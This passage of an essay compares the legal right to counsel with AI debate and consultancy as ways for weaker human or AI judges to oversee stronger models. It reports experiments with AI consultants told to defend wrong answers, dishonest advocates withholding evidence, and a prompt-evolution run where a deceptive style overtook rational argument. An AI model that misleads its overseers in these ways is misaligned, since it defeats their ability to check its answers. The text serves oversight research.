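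Seron and colleagues found that having a lawyer made a large difference in New York even before judges chosen for their helpfulness, which weakens the idea that a helpful judge can replace a lawyer. But those judges were known for guiding tenants through the court's procedures, which is less than gathering documents or investigating the dispute. Perhaps a lawyer becomes unnecessary only when the judge also takes over the lawyer's inquiries. None of these experiments tested that, because none randomly assigned cases to active and passive judges.

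### Winning more often and being right more often

All of these studies measure who won or what sentence a defendant received, not whether the court was right. When Seron and colleagues describe the effect of a lawyer as "independent of the merits of the case", they mean that the lottery gave both groups cases of similar merit, not that lawyers won whether or not the tenant deserved to.

Of 100 tenants like those in the New York experiment, 52 would lose if none were offered a lawyer, and 32 would lose if all were. The court's statistics would be the same whether the lawyers had prevented 20 wrong judgments or caused them. They would have prevented them if the 20 tenants who were saved had good defences, such as that the landlord had left them without heating, and caused them if those tenants owed every dollar and had no defence.

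The lawyers' work gives some reason to favour the first story. Legal aid staff told Seron and colleagues that lawyers worked out how much rent a tenant really owed and found cases in which the welfare agency had paid the wrong landlord. Facts like these should make a judgment more accurate. But the lawyers also negotiated more time to pay, which helps a tenant without correcting any error, and the study could not measure how much each activity contributed.

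The figures do support a more limited conclusion, that the court decided at least 10% of cases wrongly in at least one of the two groups. Because of the lottery, the share of tenants who deserved to lose, *d* per cent, should have been about the same in both. The court's error rate was at least the gap between *d* and 52 in one group and at least the gap between *d* and 32 in the other. Whatever *d* is, those gaps add up to at least 20 points, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. This assumes that every case has a single right result, which is a simplification when many cases settle, and it doesn't show which group had more errors.

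That is close to what Black needed, since he argued only that a trial without defence counsel gives no assurance of fairness. But the same reasoning applies to the life sentences in Philadelphia, where every defendant had counsel. Anderson and Heaton calculate that if public defenders had represented all the defendants in their study, about 270 fewer would have been convicted of murder. That estimate is uncertain, and even if it is right, nobody knows how many of the 270 had committed murder.

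Appeals cannot settle the matter either. About 35 of the unemployment cases were appealed further, and of the 32 or so appeals that had finished, all but one upheld the first judge's decision. That is reassuring only if the first hearing brought out the important facts. Black saw the same difficulty in the case-by-case rule.

Experimenters who study AI debate usually know the correct answers, so they can add or strengthen an advocate and count how many verdicts move towards the correct answer and how many move away from it.

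## Whether the human judge of an AI debate stands where Gideon stood

The judge of an AI debate, like the town clerk in the bridge example, usually knows less than anyone else taking part. The clerk may therefore seem to be in Gideon's position, an amateur among professionals who should be given counsel.

The comparison fails because the clerk is not a party to the debate and has no case to present or accusation to answer, whereas Gideon was defending himself at trial and stood to lose years of his freedom.

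The clerk also has powers that Gideon lacked. When Gideon asked a useful question about the poolroom's door, Judge McCrary stopped him. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judges asked the questions, told the debaters which points to answer, and chose when to stop.

Those judges could also decline to decide. Each reported a probability and was scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who says 50% at the first opportunity scores −1. A judge who is 70% sure and says so can expect about −0.88, while one who is 70% sure but claims 99% can expect about −2, so the scoring rewards admitting doubt. In three of the study's four settings, judges averaged below −1, partly because of the penalty for extra rounds, and would have done better to say 50% and stop. They averaged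 above −1 only in debates between humans, where their average was −0.89.

Trial jurors, like the human judge of an AI debate, can be less skilled than the advocates they hear. In *Gagnon v. Scarpelli* (1973), a case about probation, the U.S. Supreme Court listed the need to make a case "understandable to untrained jurors" among the differences between a criminal trial and a less formal hearing. The Court treated the jurors' lack of training as a reason to give the defendant a lawyer, and did not suggest giving the jury one.

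### Advocates without clients

Most of the roles in Gideon's first trial have a counterpart in the bridge debate:

| Gideon's trial in 1961 | The bridge debate |
|---|---|
| The prosecutor | Alice |
| The defence lawyer Gideon did not have | Bob |
| Judge McCrary, who ran the trial, and the jury, who decided it | The clerk, who does both |
| Witnesses and exhibits | Passages from the records |
| The State of Florida, which could have supplied a lawyer | The developers, who choose how many debaters to run |
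| Gideon | No obvious counterpart |

Alice and Bob do the work of lawyers, but neither has a client. For Black's argument to apply, someone or something must take the place of the unrepresented defendant. That could be the clerk after all, the correct answer, or the people a wrong verdict would harm.

### The judge as the unrepresented party

Black's first premise, that the tribunal depends on what the parties present, applies to the clerk only because the clerk is the tribunal. The other three premises do not fit. The clerk is a layman but has no case to present badly. Alice and Bob are skilled, but they oppose each other. And there is no second, neutral judge who might help the clerk.

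The judge's position is closer to Gideon's when there is only one debater. Suppose Bob is missing and Alice shows the clerk the load test from 2019. The clerk will hear about the flood inspection only if he or she thinks to ask whether anything has happened to the bridge since then. The clerk has to cross-examine Alice as well as judge her. Michael and colleagues write that in consultancy the burden of bringing out the truth is "fully on the judge".

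In that situation the second premise applies, because a person who has not read the records may not know what to ask. The third also applies, because Alice is skilled and is trying to win the clerk over. The fourth applies in an odd form, because the neutral judge who would have to make up for the missing advocate is also the person struggling without one. Some judges in the experiment did make up for it by drawing out evidence that a dishonest consultant had held back. But even a clerk who has to cross-examine is not defending anything. The clerk lacks someone to argue for the answer that Alice opposes, which is Bob's job, not the job of a lawyer for the clerk.

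A better reason for treating the judge as a party is that judges may have interests of their own. Michael and colleagues point out that when the judge is a user with a real question, the right way to read an ambiguous question depends on the user's situation and goals. They warn that debaters might talk the user into a framing that leads to an answer against the user's interests. For example, the clerk might ask whether a 40-tonne lorry can cross, though the haulier plans to send one every day for a year. If both debaters argue about a single crossing, the clerk may get a correct answer that doesn't cover a year of daily crossings.

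Here the clerk does have facts to present about the town's situation, and may present them badly. Michael and colleagues suggest letting the debaters gather information from the judge before committing to an answer, so an extra advocate is not the obvious remedy.

### The correct answer as the unrepresented party

The correct answer fits the premises of Gideon's argument much better than the judge does. The clerk sees only the passages that a debater chooses to show, so evidence for the correct answer counts only if a debater presents it. An answer cannot argue its own case, which leaves it worse off than even the least capable defendant. It faces a skilled opponent whenever a debater argues for a wrong answer, and a judge who cannot find the evidence alone cannot make up for a missing advocate. The innocent man lost his case in the same way, because his receipt stayed in a shop's files.

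Unlike Gideon, an answer in an AI debate has no rights and nothing to lose, so the debate cannot treat it unjustly. The only possible objection is that verdicts are less reliable when the correct answer has no advocate.

A court can assign a defendant a lawyer without knowing whether he is innocent, so the guilty and the innocent both get one. Developers cannot assign an advocate to just the correct answer, because if they knew which answer was correct, they would not need the debate. They can only assign one to each proposed answer, so wrong answers get advocates too.

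Criminal courts accept a similar drawback. They presume defendants innocent and generally treat convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. In a debate about a fact, neither answer has that protection. A second advocate is therefore worth having only if it corrects more verdicts than it spoils, or if the verdicts it corrects matter more than those it spoils.

Even if every answer in a debate has an advocate, the correct answer may not be among them. In the study by Michael and colleagues, each reading question had four possible answers. The team chose the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had most often picked as the best distractor, so the correct answer always had an advocate. Outside an experiment, nobody can guarantee this. Suppose the bridge's limit is really 30 tonnes, but the developers tell Alice to argue that it is 44 and Bob to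 argue that it is 40. In the 2018 design, debaters choose their own answers, so Bob could say 30 and would have a reason to do so if he expected to win with it.

### The people who bear the cost

A wrong verdict about the bridge could kill the lorry driver. Like Gideon, and unlike the clerk or the correct answer, the driver is a person with a great deal to lose from a decision that others argue about. When developers use the verdicts to train a model, the people at risk are its later users, whom nobody can identify yet.

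The first premise holds for these people, because the verdict depends on what the debaters say. The second holds in effect, although absence rather than lack of skill keeps them from presenting a case. The third is doubtful. A debater who argues for the wrong answer may endanger the driver, but it is hard to say what an advocate for everyone at risk would argue. The driver wants to be safe, while the haulier may lose a contract if the clerk wrongly turns the lorry away. The driver's advocate would argue for caution and the haulier's for boldness, whatever the records showed. If both want an accurate verdict, representing them would amount to arguing for the correct answer.

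The fourth premise is weaker here too, because a judge can take these people's interests into account without finding hidden evidence. Suppose letting a lorry onto a bridge that cannot carry it is nine times as bad as turning away one that could have crossed. If the clerk thinks the bridge is safe with probability *p*, the expected harm is 9(1 − *p*) from saying yes and *p* from saying no. These are equal when *p* is 0.9, so the clerk should say yes only when more than 90% sure the bridge is safe.

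That rule protects the driver only if the clerk's confidence is justified. A clerk who has not seen the flood inspection may feel 95% sure and send the lorry across. When Michael and colleagues ran debates between humans, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

### The court as counsel for the prisoner

People were arguing about Black's fourth premise long before *Gideon*. English courts refused lawyers to people on trial for felonies, except on points of law, even though they allowed them in civil cases and for minor offences. Sir Edward Coke, an early seventeenth-century judge, defended the rule partly on the ground that in felony cases the court itself was counsel for the prisoner. English courts began to admit defence lawyers in the 1730s, case by case, and Parliament did not grant the full right until 1836. Larson (2023) argues in *The Origins of Adversary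 Criminal Trial in America* that American jurisdictions began admitting them earlier, in the first decades of the eighteenth century.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered Coke in *Powell v. Alabama*. Justice Sutherland wrote that a judge can ensure that the court proceedings are fair, but cannot investigate the facts, direct the defence, or take part in the confidential talks between a lawyer and a client. Sutherland also quoted Zephaniah Swift, a Connecticut writer of the 1790s who called Coke's idea a "flimsy pretence". Swift allowed that the idea might have made sense when defendants could not call witnesses, because they then had no defence to prepare. On his view, a judge can replace counsel only if there is nothing to find outside the courtroom.

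Sutherland gives two kinds of reason in his reply. A judge must not direct the defence or hear the defendant's secrets, because that would mean taking a side, and a judge may also be unable to find the facts. The first kind of reason largely disappears in an AI debate, because the judge owes the debaters no neutrality. The clerk does Alice no wrong by questioning her harder than Bob, telling Bob to look for anything dated after the load test, or running the whole debate again with the sides exchanged.

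The judge still has a practical reason to be even-handed. When verdicts are used as the training reward, a judge who favours one side teaches the model that it can win on that side without good arguments. But this is only a reason to avoid bias between answers, so the judge can still investigate.

The second kind of reason, lack of ability, does apply to AI debate. The clerk is allowed to look for the flood inspection but has only ten minutes to search 900 pages. With a week and an engineering degree, the clerk might find it and need neither debater. In AI debate, the fourth premise is true to the extent that the judge cannot find the evidence without help. It will usually be true on questions that the judge cannot settle alone, which is where debate is most useful.

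An AI system could do the judge's investigating, like the magistrate in an inquisitorial system, only if developers rewarded it directly for seeking the truth. If they could do that reliably, they would not need debate. Michael and colleagues considered such a system when they compared debate with litigation. They noted that many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy happened because important evidence never came out, as lawyers would expect when one side goes unheard.

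### Hearings without an opponent

In *Gideon*, a layman faced a skilled opponent. The Supreme Court later had to decide whether laymen also need lawyers when they face no such opponent.

Gerald Scarpelli was on probation in place of a 15-year sentence for armed robbery when Illinois police caught him during a burglary. He confessed, but later said he had done so under duress. Wisconsin sent him to prison without a hearing. In *Gagnon*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to a hearing but not automatically to a lawyer. At such hearings, a parole officer, whose job is largely to help the offender, represents the state. Formal rules of evidence do not apply, and the decision-makers are familiar with probation.

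The Court told the authorities to decide case by case. They should normally provide a lawyer if the offender asks for one and either plausibly denies the violation or has an excuse that is complicated to present. The justices recognised that an unskilled person may struggle to question witnesses or pick apart complex documents. They also saw "some force" in the objection that only a lawyer may be able to discover a defence, but answered that a convicted offender has a more limited right than a person on trial. That may be a good legal answer, but it doesn't show that hearings without lawyers are accurate. *The Right to Counsel and Due Process in Probation Revocation Proceedings*, an article critical of the decision, predicted that it would increase the appeal courts' workload.

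In *Walters v. National Association of Radiation Survivors* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law from the 1860s that let a lawyer charge a veteran no more than $10 for help with a claim for disability benefits. By then the limit kept most veterans from hiring a lawyer. No official argued against a veteran's claim, and the board that decided it had to help the veteran develop the facts and had to settle reasonable doubts in the veteran's favour. Veterans' organisations also supplied trained representatives for free. The majority wrote that in these conditions "the need for counsel is considerably diminished". *Walters Revisited* reports that Congress later created an appeals court for veterans' claims, but still barred veterans from paying a lawyer before their case reached that court.

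The majority in *Walters* also relied on success rates. Veterans with a lawyer or agent won 18.3% of their appeals, while those with no representative won 15.2%. These figures are weak evidence because the claimants who had a lawyer, only about 2% of the total, were a selected group.

In both decisions the Court accepted Black's second premise, that a layman may present a complex case badly. It held that this was not enough to require a lawyer in every case when the layman faced no professional prosecutor and the people deciding had relevant expertise or a duty to help. The argument that the clerk needs counsel because of a lack of skill also relies on little more than this premise.

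The Court in *Walters* relied on the board's duty to help the veterans, and it refused to presume that the board's members were biased. People who supervise an AI system cannot start from the same trust, because they are trying to find out whether its answers are reliable. A person questioning a single AI system is therefore in a different position from the veterans, even though both proceedings are informal and nobody argues the other side. If the system is a consultant instructed to defend a wrong answer, it is a skilled advocate with no opponent, and the situation is much closer to *Gideon*.

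Both decisions also warned that lawyers change a hearing. If the offender has a lawyer, the state will usually bring one too, and the people deciding may act more like trial judges and become less lenient. In *Walters* the majority added that once many veterans hire lawyers, a veteran with a simple claim may feel obliged to hire one as well.

Something similar could happen in AI debate. A model trained to advise may list the evidence on both sides, but one trained to win has a reason to show only the evidence for its own side. Its opponent then has to supply what the model might otherwise have volunteered. A fair test would therefore compare debate with the best single adviser developers can build, as well as with a consultant that may have instructions to mislead.

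### Two meanings of "fair"

The justices in *Walters* disagreed about what makes a procedure fair. The majority asked how often the benefits system made mistakes across "the generality of cases", and whether lawyers would prevent enough of them to outweigh the drawbacks. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, objected to weighing the right to a lawyer on "a utilitarian scale of costs and benefits". He thought a veteran was entitled to consult a lawyer in a dispute with the government, however often the system made mistakes.

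The majority, then, judged fairness mostly by how well a procedure tends to reach the truth, while Stevens thought it also included a party's right to be heard with a lawyer's help. Many people share his concern with more than the result. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews research since the 1970s which found that citizens "care enormously about the process by which outcomes are reached".

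The two meanings can lead to different conclusions. If experiments showed that judges decide questions about bridges just as accurately without Bob, the developers could leave him out without making the debate less fair to anyone. A court, however, could not refuse to hear defendants even if a study showed that hearing from them never changed a verdict.

Neither debater in an AI debate has a right to speak, so the only sense of fairness that carries over in general is the tendency to reach the truth. A debate missing one advocate is therefore unfair only if its verdicts are wrong more often, or more seriously wrong, than those of a debate with both.

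Some questions involve competing interests as well as facts. *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* describes a theory in which the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished "cognitive conflicts", which are mainly about what is true, from "conflicts of interest". Whether the bridge can carry 40 tonnes is a cognitive conflict. Whether the town should ban lorries from it altogether is partly a conflict of interest between residents and hauliers, and both groups could reasonably demand a hearing. Assigning a debater to each side would not meet that demand, because the residents and hauliers would still have no chance to speak.

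## Debate with only one advocate

Consultancy, in which one advocate argues for an answer and nobody argues against it, is the closest counterpart in AI research to a trial with one lawyer. It is harsher than Gideon's first trial in one respect, because Gideon could call witnesses and address the jury in his own defense.

### Skilled debaters and hidden stories

In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on, at New York University. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters, which the judges never saw. Most people who had 45 seconds with a story got its question wrong, while everyone with unlimited time got it right.

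In most sessions the advocates were people. The researchers wanted the most skilled arguers they could find to stand in for future AI systems, so 12 of the 19 participants were undergraduates from the university's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotation, which the software marked as genuine. A consultant had twice those limits, so the judge could receive as much text per round from one consultant as from two debaters.

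Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if the two protocols were equally good (p = 0.04). The team estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers.

Debates were also quicker, averaging 2.7 rounds and revealing 3.5% of the story, against 4.0 rounds and 5.8% for consultancies. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, yet their judges did worse. The team's explanation is that a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, whereas a lone consultant has to back every claim with text.

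The comparison is imperfect because the team added consultancy only in June, four months into the work, and the mix of participants changed over the year. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but later experiments with different advocates produced results in the same direction.

### Why the judges went wrong

The team read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. One verdict could have several. The most informative causes were these:

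| Cause of the wrong verdict | Consultancies | Debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – |
| Honest advocate did not present important evidence | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest advocate | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest advocate played on the judge's false intuition | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% |

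Each column covers only about 25 wrong verdicts, so small differences between the percentages mean little. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the consultant had access to the decisive passage in the story, but the judge did not know what to ask for.

In nearly half of the debates that ended in a mistake, the advocate for the correct answer could have used the evidence but didn't. That is more like having a poor lawyer than having none. Michael and colleagues expect such errors to become rarer as debaters improve, but expect better consultants to hide evidence more effectively. Their data cannot settle whether the errors will become rarer, since, as they acknowledge, a better debater is also better at defending the wrong answer.

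### Believing the honest and the dishonest

Suppose a judge believes an honest advocate with probability *h* and a dishonest one with probability *d*. The judge is right after believing the honest advocate or disbelieving the dishonest one. If each kind of advocate appears half the time, then

accuracy = ½*h* + ½(1 − *d*) = (*h* + 1 − *d*)/2.

Dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. With an overall accuracy of 74%, that implies judges believed honest consultants about 88% of the time, since (0.88 + 1 − 0.40)/2 = 0.74. If judges had believed dishonest consultants 88% of the time too, accuracy would have fallen to 50%. Accuracy depends only on the gap between *h* and *d*, the rates at which judges believe honest and dishonest consultants. It therefore stays the same if consultants become equally more persuasive for right and wrong answers, and falls if they improve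 mainly at lying.

The formula also explains why the same study found no detectable difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human advocates. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In the consultancies, they believed GPT-4 74% of the time when it was honest and only 13% when it was dishonest, which gives (0.74 + 1 − 0.13)/2, or about 80%. GPT-4 lied so unconvincingly that judges hardly needed an opponent to expose it. It was also a weak debater, partly because it repeated itself. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted had already been quoted, compared with 3% for the human debaters.

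Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using a newer GPT-4 model on the same kind of question. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, which means they believed right consultants only eight percentage points more often than wrong ones. Making consultants more persuasive helped them most when they argued for wrong answers, and judges' accuracy fell.

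Later experiments with human judges moved from hidden stories to real-world topics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19, on which many people already hold views, and reported that accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. In the 2026 experiment on unfamiliar science and technology, Carro and colleagues found that debate helped but that consultancy made no detectable difference, with accuracy at 51.25% before consultancy and 48.75% after.

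### Nine kinds of question

When the judge can't see the story being debated, any protocol that brings out evidence has an advantage, because the judge starts with none. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues therefore tested nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the advocates could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the advocates saw, so the advocates' only advantage was ability. The ninth task combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the advocates, and four AI models of varying strength served as judges.

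Debate beat assigned consultancy on all the types of task. But a judge can also simply answer the question alone, and against that standard the results were mixed:

- When the team hid an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the article helped more.
- When nothing was hidden, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small gain and Gemini 1.0 Pro no clear one. The weakest judge did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.
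- On questions with images, debate made no clear difference.

A judge as capable as the advocates has little to learn from them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proves a related result, that consultancy can guarantee a benefit only if the judge is less capable than the best consultant. The weakest judge's results suggest that this condition is not sufficient.

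These models are also several generations old, and the team prompted them to debate but did not train them to. Newer work has found clearer gains on questions where the judge can see everything, though not for every judge. The score of Claude Sonnet 4, one of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested, fell from 84% to 77% after consultancy and from 85% to 79% after debate.

### Letting the advocate choose

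Kenton and colleagues themselves called consultancy a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the AI system choose its side and training it to be as convincing as possible. After training, the developers adopt whichever answer it picks.

Suppose that on one question the judge would believe the best argument for the correct answer 70% of the time and the best argument for the wrong answer 60% of the time. Assigned consultancy then gives an accuracy of (0.7 + 1 − 0.6)/2, or 55%. An open consultant that can predict the judge always picks the correct answer, because the judge is more likely to believe the argument for it. If the two figures are reversed, assigned consultancy gives 45% and open consultancy is always wrong. Open consultancy turns a slight advantage for either answer into a certainty. If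 the correct answer has this advantage on eight questions out of ten and the wrong answer has it on the other two, open consultancy gets 80% right and assigned consultancy gets 53%.

Roger also argued that open consultancy can work better than debate, because a model that already has a side to defend has little reason to work honestly through the long calculation needed to find the answer. A researcher replied in the comments that seeing opposing arguments together changes how convincing they are. A non-expert might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational, or one that it is irrational, when shown either on its own, but could often choose correctly after seeing both together.

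Kenton and colleagues approximated open consultancy by keeping only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one it would have chosen. Right and wrong answers convinced judges about equally in these sessions. When an opponent challenged the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones. Overall accuracy was no better with the opponent, and it was worse on the hidden-article tasks.

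This did not test Roger's proposal fully, because nobody had trained the consultants to persuade. The 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues came closer, because its solver chose its own answer. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. It peaked at 74.7% with a critic, and at 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. Open consultancy therefore worked for a while, but without an answer key the developers would not have known when to stop training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used open consultancy as its baseline, and debate beat it for three of five pairs of models.

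### A score for the protocol

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of judging in open consultancy, because a judge who always believes the advocate may score higher than one who tries to spot errors. If the advocate is right with probability *r*, the judge's accuracy is *rh* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*), where *h* is the probability that the judge believes a correct advocate and *d* is the probability that the judge believes a mistaken one. Suppose the advocate is right 90% of the time and the judge is as discerning as those who faced human consultants, with *h* at 0.88 and *d* at 0.40. That judge will be right about 85% of the time, while a judge who believes everything will be right 90% of the time.

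A trial with only a prosecutor has the same problem, since prosecutors choose whom to charge. If they mostly charge guilty people, a jury that always convicts will usually be right, but it will also convict every innocent defendant who comes before it.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed a measure that leaves out how often the advocate is right. Their agent score difference compares the reward an AI system would earn by arguing for the true answer with the reward it would earn by arguing for the false one:

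agent score difference = log *h* − log *d*.

Here *h* and *d* are the probabilities the judge assigns to the advocate's answer when it is true and when it is false. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the judge's score, log *h* − log *d*, is about 0.29. The score is zero whenever *h* equals *d*, which is also where accuracy in assigned consultancy falls to one half. For example, a judge who believes everything has *h* = *d* = 1, so an AI system facing that judge gains nothing by telling the truth.

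Their experiment used a version based on squared errors, and their formula for it simplifies to 2(*h* − *d*). That is four times the amount by which accuracy in the half-and-half case exceeds one half. Debate scored about 1.4, equivalent to an accuracy of about 85%. Consultancy scored about 0.3, or 58%. The judge, GPT-4o mini, scored 1.24, or 81%, with no advocate, so it would have done much better to ignore the consultant.

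When the judge read a single argument and asked no questions, the score was 1.23. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. That may be true, but they also changed the consultants' instructions, telling them it did not matter whether their arguments were correct. The experiment was also small, using 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model.

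### Can a sceptical judge manage with one advocate?

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) challenge the claim that a judge needs to hear both sides. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, they studied decision-makers who depend on information from people with a stake in the decision, and found that competition between those people may be unnecessary.

In the bridge example, suppose the clerk knows that the records contain one current certificate, with a limit of 20, 30 or 44 tonnes, and that Alice wants the clerk to believe the limit is as high as possible. If the limit is 44, Alice will show the certificate, so the clerk can rule out 44 if she shows nothing. She will therefore also show the certificate if the limit is 30, so that the clerk doesn't suspect 20. If she still shows nothing, the clerk can conclude that the limit is 20. The clerk learns the limit in every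 case without Bob, by assuming the worst about anything Alice leaves out.

The result requires verifiable information, and Milgrom and Roberts also require a decision-maker who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the party's preferences. Consultancy experiments meet some of these conditions, because software verifies the quotations and the judge knows that the consultant wants to win. A person questioning an ordinary chatbot, however, may not know what its training has led it to favour.

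A weak judge is the least likely to know the relevant facts. The clerk can treat a missing certificate as a bad sign only after learning that one should exist. A clerk who did not know that the bridge in the original example had two spans would have had no reason to ask about the south one. The judges who failed to extract key evidence from dishonest consultants had the same difficulty.

Sophistication is easier to improve. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that an AI judge agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. They trained the judge on human verdicts to make it more sceptical, then tested it on hidden-story questions:

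| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Even the more sceptical judge did worst with one advocate. Most of the improvement from adding a second came from hearing a case for each answer, and little from letting the advocates reply to each other. Training led debaters to quote more of the story and consultants to repeat themselves. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in their first.

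Competition can make up for some of what a judge does not know. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise another point from Milgrom and Roberts, that all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. Assigning a debater to each of two answers meets that condition when one of the answers is correct. But the debater must also find the evidence and show it. In 46% of the New York University debates that judges decided wrongly, the honest debater left out important evidence despite having access to the whole story.

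## Giving both sides a copy of the same model

The developers of an AI debate can match the two sides' advocates much more closely than a court can, because the same model can argue both sides. A court can assign a defendant a lawyer but cannot make that lawyer as good as the prosecutor. Michael and colleagues made this argument in reply to critics of adversarial trials when comparing AI debate with litigation.

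The American judge Marvin Frankel complained in 1977 that results depend on which advocate has more skill and a better stock of tricks. He added that trials had become so slow and expensive that lawyers often chose plea bargains instead, sometimes against their clients' interests. The law professor Keith Findley pointed out that American prosecutors have more money than defence lawyers, as well as help from the police and forensic laboratories and access to the crime scene. He also objected that advocates can keep evidence secret before the trial to catch their opponents unprepared. Jerome Frank, another judge, argued in 1949 that partisan advocates distort the facts, for instance in how they handle witnesses.

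Michael and colleagues answered that identical debaters may remove differences in skill and access to information, and that AI systems can hold long debates far more easily than people in a courtroom. They had no similar answer to Frank, and they consider it an open question whether a judge who weighs two hostile versions of the facts will reach the truth.

The reply works only if the two copies also have the same records, tools and time to think. A copy without them is much like a defence lawyer who cannot visit the crime scene. Developers control all three, which no court does for lawyers.

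### Training a model against itself

Quanta Magazine reports that in 2018 language models were still too weak to test debate, so its inventors relied on conceptual arguments and a toy experiment. OpenAI compared the training method to that of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game and cannot tell which moves were better. In self-play, the opponent is never far ahead or behind, because it improves whenever the learner does.

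Arnesen and colleagues used self-play to train a small Llama 3 model. They first trained it on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then had it debate copies of itself about stories that the judge could not see. In each practice debate, they picked one side at random for training. Whenever that side spoke, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. Each debater had two turns, so there were four endings. At each ending, the judge, a version of GPT-4, gave its confidence in the chosen side. The reward for a speech was the average confidence over the endings that followed it.

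Training then made the model more likely to write the better speech of each pair, and pushed harder when the difference was larger. If the two speeches earned rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the target probability of preferring the first was

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

That is about 80% for rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, but less than 52% for rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, so a difference that may be noise hardly changes the model.

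Both debaters share the same weights, the numbers in a model that training adjusts, so anything the model learns while arguing for one answer is available to it when it argues for the other. If Alice learns to win by cutting a quotation short, Bob can soon do the same, and he has a reason to learn to look for the missing part.

Self-play makes progress harder to measure, because a model wins half of its debates against itself whether or not it is improving. Researchers therefore match it against versions from other stages of training. In these matches, Arnesen and colleagues' model won about 67% of its debates after self-play, compared with 31% when it had learned only from transcripts.

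### Better debaters and better verdicts

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested whether two equally good advocates simply cancel each other out. They built 20 debaters from four language models by varying how much effort went into picking persuasive arguments. They used a tournament to rate each debater on the Elo scale used in chess, then had each one debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge chose the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive.

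The Elo formula shows how this can happen. A debater rated *E*₁ beats one rated *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

Khan and colleagues gave each debater one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing wrong ones. When a debater faces its own copy, the judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between those two ratings. If there is no difference, the judge is right half the time. If the debater is rated 100 points higher when arguing for the correct answer, the judge is right 64% of the time, and a 200-point difference raises this to 76%, the accuracy their AI judges reached. Debate between copies therefore works only when the correct answer is easier to argue for. The correct answer was easier to argue for in this experiment, and its advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive.

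Arnesen and colleagues found the same trend when they trained debaters instead of selecting their best arguments. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points during training, while training consultants did not detectably improve it. Debaters' win rates with the judge used in training had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with a different judge, GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters had learned arguments that are convincing in general, while the consultants had partly learned the weaknesses of one judge. However, verdicts were just as accurate when each debater spoke only once and could not reply.

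Both experiments also partly answer Frank. Although the debaters were partisan, software checked their quotations, so they could choose which facts to present but not invent them. Khan and colleagues warn that without such checks, a debater could make up an alternative story that the judge could not disprove.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), Reedi, Gaven and colleagues kept one model fixed and evolved better prompts for it. They started with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality and emotional appeal, and held debates between them for 20 generations, dropping the worse half each time. In one run, prompts with higher Elo ratings tended to produce more accurate verdicts (a correlation of 0.89). That correlation is probably inflated, because the team deliberately kept one family of prompts inept for comparison. In another run, the rational style led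 for most generations, but deception overtook it in the last two.

With newer models, it is still unclear how much equal debaters help. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate between two copies of the same model raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90% but did not help another, Claude Sonnet 4.

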